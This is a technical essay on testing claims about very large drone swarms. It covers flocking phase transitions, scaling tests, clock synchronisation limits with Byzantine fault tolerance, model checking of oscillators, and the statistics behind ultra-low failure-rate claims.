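Agents in a flock change neighbours as they move, which the fixed grid leaves out. The standard model of this case dates from 1995 and comes from Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Points move at constant speed in a square whose opposite edges join up. At each step, every point takes the average heading of all points within a radius $r$, itself included, and adds a random error:

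$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i$$

The error is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the points move in all directions and $P$ is close to 0. When the noise falls below a threshold, they settle on a common direction that no rule specifies. Raising the density has the same effect. Physicists call this kind of change a phase transition and compare this one to a metal becoming magnetic as it cools.

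Movement helps the flock stay ordered. Ginelli (2015) gives a simple argument for this in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*. On a flat grid with fixed neighbours, heading errors spread slowly and their combined effect grows with the logarithm of the grid's size, so a large enough grid loses its common direction. Moving points carry their errors to new neighbours. This dilutes the errors faster, so the flock can stay ordered at any size.

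But small flocks can mislead us about how order breaks down. Vicsek and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 points and concluded that $P$ rises smoothly from 0 as the noise falls. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, found that it jumps, and that the smooth rise was a finite-size effect, which appears only because the system is small. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007) found the jump at every finite density and speed. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) instead reported a smooth transition with as many as 131,044 slow-moving points.

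By 2015, according to Ginelli, there was a general consensus that the transition is a jump. In large systems, dense bands of aligned points travel through a disordered background, though the bands can take several hundred thousand points to appear. The system size required seems to grow without limit as the points' speed falls, which probably explains why the transition looked smooth for slow points. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) still describes the transition as a jump, though a weak one.

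Swarm tests can miss behavior if the simulations are too small. Researchers took about ten years to find the bands for this reason, even though the model has only one rule and three adjustable quantities. Near the threshold, a large system also switches between order and disorder, so an average $P$ of 0.5 may describe a state the flock is rarely in.

A large flock can lose its order even well away from the threshold. In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) put one fixed disc in a simulated flock of about two million points, twice as many as in the swarm in the running example. The disc was 22 interaction radii across, and the square containing the flock was 1,024 wide. Occasionally a dense group formed behind the disc and moved against the flow. It grew as more points joined it, swept through the square and reversed the whole flock. With about 34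 million points, the flock almost never recovered, and the average order kept falling as the system grew.

An opposing group could reverse the flock in only part of the ordered range. On the noise scale that Codina and colleagues use, the flock is ordered below about 0.56, but below 0.40 no opposing group, however dense, could reverse it. These thresholds don't apply to drones, because the simulated flock is made of points that have no size and do not steer around obstacles. The safer conclusion is that a large flock needs a wide margin from the transition to disorder, and that tests of it should include obstacles.

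The problem remains when each agent follows a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of everyone within a radius. Ginelli thought this rule prevented the bands, but Codina and colleagues cite newer work in which they still formed.

Ordered flocks also have uneven density. In a region that holds 10,000 points on average, the count would typically vary by about 100 if the points were independent. Ginelli reports that in an ordered flock the variation grows as the 0.8 power of the average rather than the square root, which gives about 1,600, up to a constant factor. Repulsion between real drones should reduce this variation, but crowding would bring drones closer together and load the radio channel, so a test should log local density as well as headings.

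### A test across swarm sizes

Since size can change the behaviour, a test has to vary size on its own:

1. Keep the software, control settings and density the same. When the number of agents doubles, double the area or volume they fly in. Nobody can fix the noise outdoors, so record wind, positioning errors and lost messages, and compare only flights where these were similar.
2. Choose sizes that multiply, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeat the flight several times at each.
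3. Fit more than one plausible curve to the results, for the worst cases as well as the averages.
4. Write down what each curve predicts for the next size, with a margin of error, before flying it.
5. Fly the next size and discard the curves that miss. If they all miss, the behaviour has changed in a way the smaller tests did not reveal, and there is no basis for extrapolating.

An invented example shows why the prediction matters. Suppose $1-P$, the shortfall from perfect order, is 0.0002 with 10 agents, 0.0003 with 100 and 0.0004 with 1,000. A logarithmic curve fits these values exactly, and a power law through the first and last is off by less than 0.00002 at the middle one. For a million agents, the logarithmic curve predicts a $P$ of 0.9993, which would meet the claim, but the power law predicts 0.9989, which would not. For 10,000 agents, the two curves predict shortfalls of 0.00050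 and 0.00057 respectively, so careful measurements from a flight of that size could show which curve fits better.

Edge agents complicate the fit because they have fewer neighbours and make up a larger share of small swarms. They are 36% of the agents in a 10 by 10 square but only 0.4% in a 1,000 by 1,000 square. Results from small swarms therefore depend heavily on edge agents and reveal rather little about the interior, and the smallest sizes may not fit the same curve as the rest.

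The test should also measure how far the swarm is from a phase transition, by weakening the alignment or adding noise at each swarm size until order breaks down. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled their simulated swarm from ten drones to twenty, it needed about twice the alignment strength to become equally ordered, so a setting well above the threshold for ten drones could be right at the threshold for twenty. Simulation alone may also overstate the safety margin. The unstable region lay at alignment strengths of 0.05 to 0.075 in their simulation of ten drones but at 0.1 to 0.2 in flight, so a setting of 0.1 would have looked safe in simulation.

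### Results at different sizes so far

Published tests rarely meet these conditions. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) found that the accuracy of simulated groups fell once they exceeded about 10 to 15 robots, because the robots got in each other's way. Crowding rose with the number of robots, so the decline does not show how a larger group would perform with more room. In *Bugs with Features*, the arena was effectively unlimited, and larger swarms still took longer to align and ended up less ordered.

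*Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) covers a much wider range of group sizes, presumably in simulation. Groups of 24 to 96 four-legged robots left a fenced circle through two exits, and groups of 128 to 512 crossed a maze. Doubling the group in the circle less than doubled the time it took to leave. Most of the robots in the maze finished, but some backed away suddenly when others came into view, which caused collisions and falls. Performance was measured by the share of robots that reached the finish, so the results are more about traffic than about whether the swarm moved as one group. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) goes no higher than eight robots and calls tests with many physical robots "often prohibitively expensive".

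Larger physical swarms can be more vulnerable to broken robots. Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, describes ten robots that stay together while heading for an infrared beacon. If a robot's motors fail but its other parts still work, it anchors the swarm, because the others try to stay near it. The swarm took 870 seconds on average to get free. Winfield estimates that this time grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot, and that the swarm can tolerate such failures in 10% of its members at once. If each robot fails once in eight hours on average, a swarm of ten can expect 0.3 new failures during one escape. With 33 robots the expected number reaches the 10% limit, and with 100 it is about three times the limit. More reliable motors would raise the size at which a swarm reaches the limit, but the expected share of failed robots would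 still grow with the size of the swarm.

The largest autonomous flock that Balázs and colleagues knew of in 2023 was their own, with 52 drones. They also mention a 2017 American Air Force video of 100 small fixed-wing aircraft flying together, but do not count it as a scientific result because it gives no details of the coordination. A million agents is about 19,000 times as many as 52. If each test used at most ten times as many agents as the one before, reaching a million would take at least five more rounds of predicting and flying, the last with all million agents.

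## Testing whether the agents keep common time

The timing part of the invented claim requires the clocks of any two agents in radio range to agree to within one millisecond, even for ten minutes after the agents lose satellite signals. Engineers also use "synchronised" for two other kinds of agreement, so a maker's evidence may be about one of those instead.

Agents' clocks agree if they show the same time at the same instant. Their phases agree if the agents are at the same point of a repeating cycle, such as a radio schedule that restarts every second. On that schedule, two agents can agree perfectly on phase while their clocks differ by exactly one second. Agents can also agree on the step of a task, such as when all have finished climbing and begun to turn. An agent with a perfect clock may still be climbing because it missed the message to turn. A video of drones flashing in unison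 is therefore evidence only of phase agreement.

Timing errors can become safety problems because agents use time to predict where others are. Suppose two drones approach each other at 10 metres per second and their clocks differ by 150 milliseconds. One drone's estimate of the other's position is then wrong by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 metres, enough to eliminate a planned separation of 1.5 metres. Any message delay that the drone fails to allow for adds to this error.

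At the same speed, a clock error of one millisecond adds one centimetre of position error, which is less than the positioning error of most drones. The claimed limit is therefore much stricter than collision avoidance seems to need, and a swarm could fail it and still be safe. There may be a good reason for the limit, such as a radio schedule with very short slots, but an assessor should ask what it is.

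### How agents come to share a time

The simplest source of common time is satellite navigation. The receiver emits an electrical pulse once a second, and *Clock Synchronization for Drone-Based Entanglement Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) gives the accuracy of clocks set this way as 10 to 20 nanoseconds. This is at least 50,000 times finer than a millisecond, so with good reception, a millisecond error is more likely to come from software that reads the pulse late than from the satellites. But the receiver needs a clear view of the sky, and interference can cut off many agents at once.

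Without satellites, agents can compare clocks by exchanging messages. Agent A notes the time $t_1$ on its own clock as it sends a message. Agent B notes $t_2$ on arrival and $t_3$ as it replies, and A notes $t_4$ when the reply arrives. A then estimates how far B's clock is ahead:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

The delays cancel if they are equal in both directions. If the message takes 6 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes 2, the estimate is wrong by 2 milliseconds, and the four readings do not reveal the error.

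Agents can use such comparisons to all follow one root agent, as in the Flooding Time Synchronisation Protocol, or to repeatedly average their clocks with their neighbours' clocks, as in the Gradient Time Synchronisation Protocol. *Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation* (Gainer, Linker and colleagues, 2018) points out that an unreliable network may have to keep choosing new roots, which can slow or prevent synchronisation. Averaging therefore seems better suited to a swarm.

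Pulse-coupled oscillators are modelled on fireflies. Each agent runs a repeating timer and "fires", or broadcasts a short pulse, at the end of each cycle. An agent that receives a pulse moves its timer forward. If this takes the timer past the end of the cycle, the agent fires too, and from then on the two fire together. Mirollo and Strogatz proved in 1990 that all the oscillators end up firing together from almost any starting point, assuming that they are identical and that every pulse reaches every other oscillator immediately. *The Power of Synchronisation* (Gainer, Linker and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lucarelli and Wang later showed that the network only needs to be connected. Because a pulse carries no timestamp, this method produces phase agreement but not clock agreement.

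Kuramoto's model describes oscillators that influence each other continuously. Oscillator $i$ has a phase $\theta_i$ and a natural frequency $\omega_i$:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

The sine terms speed up an oscillator that is slightly behind the others and slow down one that is slightly ahead. The coupling $K$ sets the strength of this effect. If $K$ is too small, the differences in natural frequency win and the phases drift apart. Above a critical value, some of the oscillators lock together:

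$$K_c = \frac{2}{\pi\, g(\bar\omega)}$$

Here $g(\bar\omega)$ is the height of the distribution of natural frequencies at its centre. The formula holds when the population is very large, every oscillator influences every other equally and without delay, and the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, $K_c$ is about $1.6\sigma$.

A real swarm breaks most of these conditions, since agents reach only their neighbours and messages take time. Passing the threshold also shows little, because just above $K_c$ the order parameter (computed from phases instead of headings) is barely above zero. With the bell curve, raising it to 0.999 requires a coupling of about 14 times $K_c$. Even then, with a one-second cycle, the typical phase error would be about 7 milliseconds, so a high order parameter for phases cannot support a one-millisecond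 claim.

### Limits that grow with the network

The clock error that can build up across a swarm depends on the network's diameter, which is the number of hops a message needs between the two agents farthest apart. *Tight Bounds for Clock Synchronization* (Lenzen, Locher and Wattenhofer, 2010) cites a proof that no method can guarantee an error below half the diameter times the uncertainty in message delay. The factor of a half arises for the same reason as the 2-millisecond error above. If the clocks must also stay as close to real time as their hardware allows, this minimum roughly doubles.

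Fan and Lynch proved in 2004 that the clock error between neighbours can depend on the size of the whole network as well as on the link between them. In the worst case, the error between some pair of neighbours must grow at least as fast as $\log D/\log\log D$, where $D$ is the network's diameter. A radio schedule with slots of fixed length would therefore fail in a large enough network, even if no agent had more neighbours than before.

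Part of the difficulty is that an agent whose clock is behind one neighbour's and ahead of another's cannot move closer to both. The problem gets much worse if every agent simply sets its clock to the highest value it has received. When slow messages suddenly become fast, a much higher value can pass quickly along a chain of agents, and each agent's clock jumps forward when the value arrives. The last agent to jump is then briefly ahead of its next neighbour by an amount proportional to the diameter of the whole network.

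Lenzen, Locher and Wattenhofer's method avoids such jumps. Each agent regularly broadcasts its clock value and its estimate of the highest value in the network. It runs its clock either at the normal rate or slightly faster, depending on how far ahead or behind its neighbours are. The three proved that the worst error between neighbours grows only with the logarithm of the network's diameter, and that no method can do much better.

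A textbook chapter, *Gradient Clock Synchronization* (2021), gives a formula for this kind of guarantee:

$$L \le 2\kappa\left\lceil \log_\sigma \frac{G}{\kappa}\right\rceil$$

$L$ is the largest error between neighbours, and $G$ is the largest between any two agents. $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the error in an agent's estimate of a neighbour's clock. *PALS* (2023), which applies the method to clocks on a computer chip, explains that the base $\sigma$ is the amount by which agents may speed up their clocks divided by the rate at which the clocks drift.

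The table applies the formula to square formations in which each agent exchanges messages with its four nearest neighbours. It assumes that the delay uncertainty and $\kappa$ are both 10 microseconds, $\sigma$ is 10, and $G$ is the diameter times the delay uncertainty.

| Agents | Diameter in hops | Largest error between any two | Guaranteed limit between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.18 ms | 0.04 ms |
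| 10,000 | 198 | 2 ms | 0.06 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 20 ms | 0.08 ms |

On these assumptions, a swarm of a million agents could meet the one-millisecond limit between neighbours without satellites, but not between every pair of agents. The result depends heavily on the 10-microsecond uncertainty in recorded times, which would require hardware that records the time as the radio sends or receives. Recording the time in ordinary software, with an uncertainty of one millisecond, would make every error in the table 100 times larger, and even the smallest swarm would no longer be guaranteed to meet the limit.

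The proof also assumes that messages are never lost, that delays and drift stay within fixed limits, and that the network does not change. Swarms violate at least the first and last of these assumptions. But the worst case may be too pessimistic. Lenzen, Locher and colleagues argue in *Clock Synchronization* that drift changes gradually in practice and that random delays describe a radio network better than delays chosen by an opponent. If delays are random and independent, the error between distant agents grows roughly with the square root of the diameter. For the million-agent square, that is a factor of about 45 instead of 1,998. However, interference could delay many messages together, so a safety case should not rely on the smaller figure without measurements.

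### Byzantine agents

All these limits assume that agents report their actual clock readings. A fault or an attack can make an agent Byzantine, meaning that it may send false information and send different information to different agents. To tolerate $f$ Byzantine clocks without signed messages, a group needs at least $3f+1$ clocks in total.

Three clocks are too few to tolerate one faulty clock. Suppose A's clock reads 0 milliseconds and B's reads 10. The Byzantine agent C tells A that its clock reads −10 and tells B that it reads 20. Each working agent drops the highest and lowest of its three readings and adopts the one left, so A keeps 0 (from −10, 0 and 10) and B keeps 10 (from 0, 10 and 20). Neither agent adjusts its clock, so the gap between them never closes. Dolev, Halpern and Strong proved in the 1980s that no other rule solves the problem.

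With a fourth agent whose working clock reads 5, A has the readings −10, 0, 5 and 10. It drops the extremes and averages the rest to get 2.5. B has 0, 5, 10 and 20 and gets 7.5. The gap between A and B has halved, and it will at least halve again in each round, whatever C sends. If agents sign their messages and pass them on, they can prove that C sent conflicting values, so fewer clocks are enough.

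A swarm of a million agents cannot tolerate 333,333 Byzantine ones in every arrangement. An agent with six neighbours compares seven clocks, including its own, so three Byzantine neighbours are too many. The simple rule also assumes that every clock can exchange readings with every other. *Fault Tolerant Gradient Clock Synchronization* (2019) extends the protection to larger networks by grouping clocks into clusters. The difference between working clocks in the same cluster stays within a limit set by drift, message delay and delay uncertainty.

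Neither extra clocks nor signatures help if the agents all receive the same false satellite time, because their clocks would shift together and the offsets between them would stay small. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) examines false signals that shift a whole formation without distorting it. The drones share their raw satellite measurements to detect the attack, but they lose most of the evidence that a test with known clocks would have, because each receiver's clock offset is unknown. If an attacker reached only part of a swarm, the largest clock offsets would probably appear at the edge of the affected area, where neighbours follow different times.

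### Why small tests look too good

The largest clock offset in a large swarm is much larger than in a small one, even if every agent's clock is equally good, because more agents give more chances for an extreme value. The table gives the median size of the largest offset from the correct time, in standard deviations, assuming offsets are independent. The heavy-tailed column uses a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. This distribution resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often.

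| Agents | Normal offsets | Heavy-tailed offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 85 |

Suppose the clock offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. Ten agents in two rows of five have 13 neighbouring pairs, and the worst pair would typically differ by about 0.5 milliseconds, so this swarm would pass. A million agents in a square, with equally accurate clocks, have about two million such pairs. The worst would differ by about 1.4 milliseconds, which fails the claim.

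The heavy-tailed clocks look slightly better than the normal ones with ten agents, but clearly worse with a thousand. Real clocks could plausibly have heavy tails, because a busy processor may usually read a pulse promptly but occasionally read it very late. Testing ten agents for longer would catch more of these late readings, but it would still cover only ten pieces of hardware.

Comparing pairs of agents can miss errors that the agents share. If a group of agents follows the same wrong reference, their clocks agree with each other, and large offsets appear only between that group and its neighbours. A small test may include only one such group and miss the error.

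### A test procedure

The test needs a time reference that the agents do not use to set their clocks. The tester can broadcast a radio pulse and have each agent's hardware record the agent's clock reading when the pulse arrives. After subtracting the pulse's travel time, about 3 microseconds per kilometre, the tester compares the readings to get the offset between any two agents' clocks.

An agent's own log is not enough to show that it keeps common time with the others. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025) reports clock offsets from a farm robot that used the program Chrony to synchronize its clock to satellite time. Chrony measured each offset against the same satellite receiver it used to correct the clock, so an error in the receiver would not show up in these figures.

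The reference needs checking too. *Drone Beam Mapping of the TONE Radio Dish Array* (2025) used a satellite-controlled clock to timestamp its radio data, but the clock did not have constant power and stored wrong times. The researchers rebuilt the sequence from a hardware counter and then had to estimate the remaining offset separately for each drone flight. *Geometry-Based Drift Compensation for Distributed Channel Sounding Measurements in Dynamic Drone Scenarios* (2025) compared radio measurements with the drone's accurately known position and found that satellite-controlled clocks drifted, falling short of their theoretical nanosecond accuracy. It is therefore safer to use two references of different kinds.

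With the reference in place, the tester logs every agent's offset at least once a second, along with its satellite reception, its temperature and the neighbours whose messages it receives. The conditions should include:

- **Cold start.** Switch the agents on at different times and log from the first second. Most of the outliers in *The Rosario Dataset v2* came early, before the clock settled, which took less than 30 seconds. The test should also confirm that an agent refuses to take off before its clock has settled.
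- **Loss of satellite time.** Block the signals for all agents, then for only half of them, for at least the ten minutes in the claim. Two cheap quartz clocks, one 20 parts per million fast and the other equally slow, drift apart by a millisecond in 25 seconds and by 24 milliseconds in ten minutes. Without corrections from messages, their rates would have to match to within 1.7 parts per million.
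- **Lost messages.** Drop messages at random, then in long bursts, then in one direction only, so that an agent can receive but not be heard. Include a run without any losses, because some timing methods do worse when every message arrives.
- **A split and a rejoining.** Keep two groups out of radio range of each other, without satellite time, and then bring them back together.
- **Long runs.** Continue through changes in temperature and past the point where counters overflow. A 32-bit counter of microseconds returns to zero after about 72 minutes, so an hour's test would miss a fault there.

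The split will probably require a change to the claim. The two groups' clocks may drift apart even if the agents within each group stay closely synchronized, so agents that come back into range can differ by far more than a millisecond. Lenzen, Locher and colleagues note that no method can prevent this, because a new link can join agents whose clocks already disagree. According to *Optimal Gradient Clock Synchronization in Dynamic Networks* (2010), the minimum time needed to correct the error grows with the size of the network and is longer for a stricter target. The claim should therefore allow a stated period after first contact, during which agents keep a larger distance and do not rely on each other's timestamps.

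The pass criterion should apply to the worst neighbouring pair, not the average:

> In every second of every run, the clock offset between any two agents in radio range, plus the measurement error, stays below one millisecond. Pairs that have just come into range have 60 seconds to meet this limit and keep the larger separation until they do. A missing log entry counts as a failure.

The 60 seconds is an invented figure, and the real one would have to come from the design. If the agents also have to change tasks together, that needs its own criterion, such as the longest time two neighbours may spend on different steps. Repeating the tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, as in the coherence tests, shows how quickly the worst pair's timing difference grows as agents are added.

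### Model checking of synchronising oscillators

Tests sample only some starting points and patterns of lost messages. Model checking, which automatically searches every behaviour of a mathematical model, can cover all the starting points and patterns if the model is small. Gainer, Linker, Dixon, Hustadt and Fisher applied it to pulse-coupled oscillators in several papers, using PRISM, a model checker that also calculates probabilities.

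*Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation* uses a model in which time moves in whole steps and each oscillator counts from 1 to, say, 10 before it fires. A pulse moves another oscillator forward by its current step times the number of oscillators firing times a coupling constant, rounded to a whole number. The rounding can affect which oscillators fire, as one of the paper's examples shows. Of eight oscillators, five are at step 10, one is at step 7 and two are at step 6, and the coupling constant is 0.115. The five fire. The one at step 7 moves forward by 4 in addition to its normal step, passes 10 and fires too. If its pulse gets through, the last two receive six pulses, also move forward by 4, and fire with the rest. If its pulse is lost, they move forward by only 3, reach step 10 and do not fire with the others.

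*Investigating Parametric Influence on Discrete Synchronisation Protocols using Quantitative Model Checking* (Gainer, Linker and colleagues) checked networks of 3 to 7 oscillators with cycles of 4 to 10 steps. It varied the refractory period, the part of the cycle in which an oscillator ignores pulses and can switch off its radio to save energy. The networks synchronised in almost all cases when the refractory period was shorter than half the cycle, but the probability of synchronising fell rapidly with longer periods.

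When no pulses were lost, however, some networks never synchronised, because rounding removed small corrections and separate groups kept repeating the same pattern. Occasional losses broke the pattern. A test engineer who assumed that perfect radio reception was the easy case might well leave it out of the tests and miss this fault.

The size of the model limits the method. Memory use rose from about 125 megabytes for 3 oscillators to 1,600 megabytes for 7. In *The Power of Synchronisation*, the group could check up to 8 oscillators starting from any state, and 10 to 35 if all but one to three were already synchronised. A refractory period of three steps out of ten gave the best balance of speed and energy use. In the larger networks, a rejoining oscillator generally synchronised faster because more pulses pushed it forward at the same time. The group saved memory by counting how many oscillators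 were at each step instead of tracking them individually, and *Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation* proves that this is sound. Leaving out the moments when no oscillator fires cut the model of 8 oscillators from 48,621 states to 11,441.

These results help with choosing a refractory period and finding rounding faults, but they can't support the millisecond claim. Gainer and colleagues note that real cycles often last at least several seconds. If a three-second cycle has ten steps, oscillators on the same step could be up to 300 milliseconds apart, twice the error that used up the 1.5-metre separation. The modelled oscillators also run at exactly the same rate, so once synchronised they stay that way, whereas real clocks drift. In the model, every oscillator can also reach every other, which a million agents could not do.

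Dixon, in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, asks how anyone can be sure that a property verified for $n$ robots still holds for $n+1$. The group's own results give a reason to worry, because synchronisation times in one of the two timing methods they checked peaked at certain sizes between 3 and 7 oscillators, instead of changing smoothly, when few pulses were lost. Rounding probably caused the peaks.

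## Working out how much failure-free operation a failure rate requires

Under the failure-rate part of the invented claim, the million-agent swarm has fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per swarm-hour, at 95% confidence. To support this, the maker would have to fly the swarm for about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

### The zero-failure bound

If each flight has a chance $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ flights all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

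$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This "rule of three" is where the 3% for the bus with 100 good mornings came from.

Claims about failures per hour need a slightly different formula. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) models a program that runs $K$ times an hour and has the same small chance $p$ of failing each time. The program's chance of surviving $T$ hours is $(1-p)^{KT}$, which is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda T}$ with a failure rate of $\lambda = Kp$ per hour. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives a bound of $\lambda \approx 3/T$.

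| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one system running non-stop | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 4.6 billion |

Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has the same figures of 3 billion and 4.6 billion hours for its most demanding level.

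Daniels and Tudor doubt that such formulas apply to software at all. Most programs store information between runs, so their chance of failing can change. In one of their examples, a program counts its runs and fails when the counter returns to zero. It succeeds 65,535 times, which would put the bound on its chance of failing below 0.005%, but it is certain to fail on the next run.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that a faulty program always fails in the same circumstances, but argues that engineers still need probabilities because nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. This argument seems right, but it only helps if the dangerous circumstances arise about as often in the test as in service. If the counter would overflow only after the test has ended, the formula makes the system look safer than it is.

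### What one failure does

If the swarm has one failure in $T$ hours, the bound is the rate at which one failure or none would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T}(1+\lambda T) = 0.05, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{4.7}{T}$$

One failure in three billion hours would raise the bound from $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$. To support the original claim despite that failure, the test would have to last 4.7 billion hours. The maker also has to set the length of the test beforehand, because extending it after each failure gives the swarm more than one chance to pass.

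One failure in 10,000 swarm-hours, which would refute the claim, would put the bound at about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour.

### Fixes and updates

Engineers normally correct the fault and continue. Littlewood recommends treating the corrected software as a new program and counting only the hours since the correction. Earlier hours provide no evidence of whether the correction introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program.

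Daniels and Tudor extend this to every software change, unless the maker can justify keeping the earlier hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires the tested version to be the one the claim is about. Under this rule, a swarm that flies day and night but gets new software every 30 days never has more than 720 hours on one version, so the bound on its failure rate never falls below about 0.4% per hour, however many years it flies.

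Discarding all earlier evidence may be too strict. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that if a maker can show convincingly that an update did not reduce safety, the old hours can count as if the new version had flown them. But this is hard to show convincingly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 hours. That chance alone adds $10^{-5}$ per hour to the expected failure rate, 10,000 times the claimed limit.

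### Why more copies and more debugging do not close the gap

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined whether testing could establish the failure rates required of flight software. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about 10 billion hours on average. They then calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure:

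| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even after this wait, a single failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that projects could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

Drones are much cheaper, and a million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months. But a million copies running for an hour do not test everything that one copy running for a million hours does. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails. Testing a million copies over one summer would not reveal the fault, and all of them would fail on the next 29 February.

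The invented claim is also about swarms, so each unit tested has to be a whole swarm. Collecting three billion swarm-hours in ten years would take about 34,000 swarms, or 34 billion drones.

Reliability-growth models are another possible shortcut. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the fault and continue, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, removing six faults had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. They extended the curve to that level and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

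Finding the last fault in a slow system that receives one input a minute would take 19 to 66 years, even if the system were tested a thousand times faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

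Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and they fail independently, two will fail together at a rate of about $10^{-10}$. If the versions instead share some mistakes and fail together at a rate of $10^{-7}$, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

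### What a clean record says about the future

Most people who read a test report want to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of evidence. For an observer with no strong prior belief, they gave every possible rate equal weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

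$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving $t$ hours at rate $\lambda$, and the rest is the revised belief about $\lambda$. If $t$ equals $t_0$, the overall chance of survival is one half. A swarm that has flown for 1,000 hours without a catastrophe has an even chance of flying another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of flying another 10,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours first.

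Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every failure rate equal weight is rather unrealistic. It treats a rate between one and two failures an hour as no less likely than a rate between zero and one, and few engineers would believe that of a system they were willing to fly. But a more favourable prior belief needs its own justification. They looked for priors that would let 1,000 failure-free hours justify a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the observer had to believe before any testing that the chance was 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

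A developer's good record gives only limited prior confidence in a new product. If a method has produced $n$ products and all of them met their reliability target, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next one will too, which is 86% after five successes. This estimate applies only if the new product resembles the old ones and someone has established that the old ones met the target.

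These limits apply to what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service. Littlewood notes that some systems, including recent civil aircraft, later turned out to be as reliable as their makers had said.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something before testing starts, from proofs, simulations or careful design, but that knowledge is hard to turn into numbers. A standard Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve that they cannot justify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an approach for experts who can support only a partial belief. In this approach, later called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one or two defensible statements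 and derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose the target is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American average for human drivers. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death, which Strigini (2021) equates to 100 cars driving non-stop for 12.5 years. Now suppose the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was at least a hundred times safer than the target.

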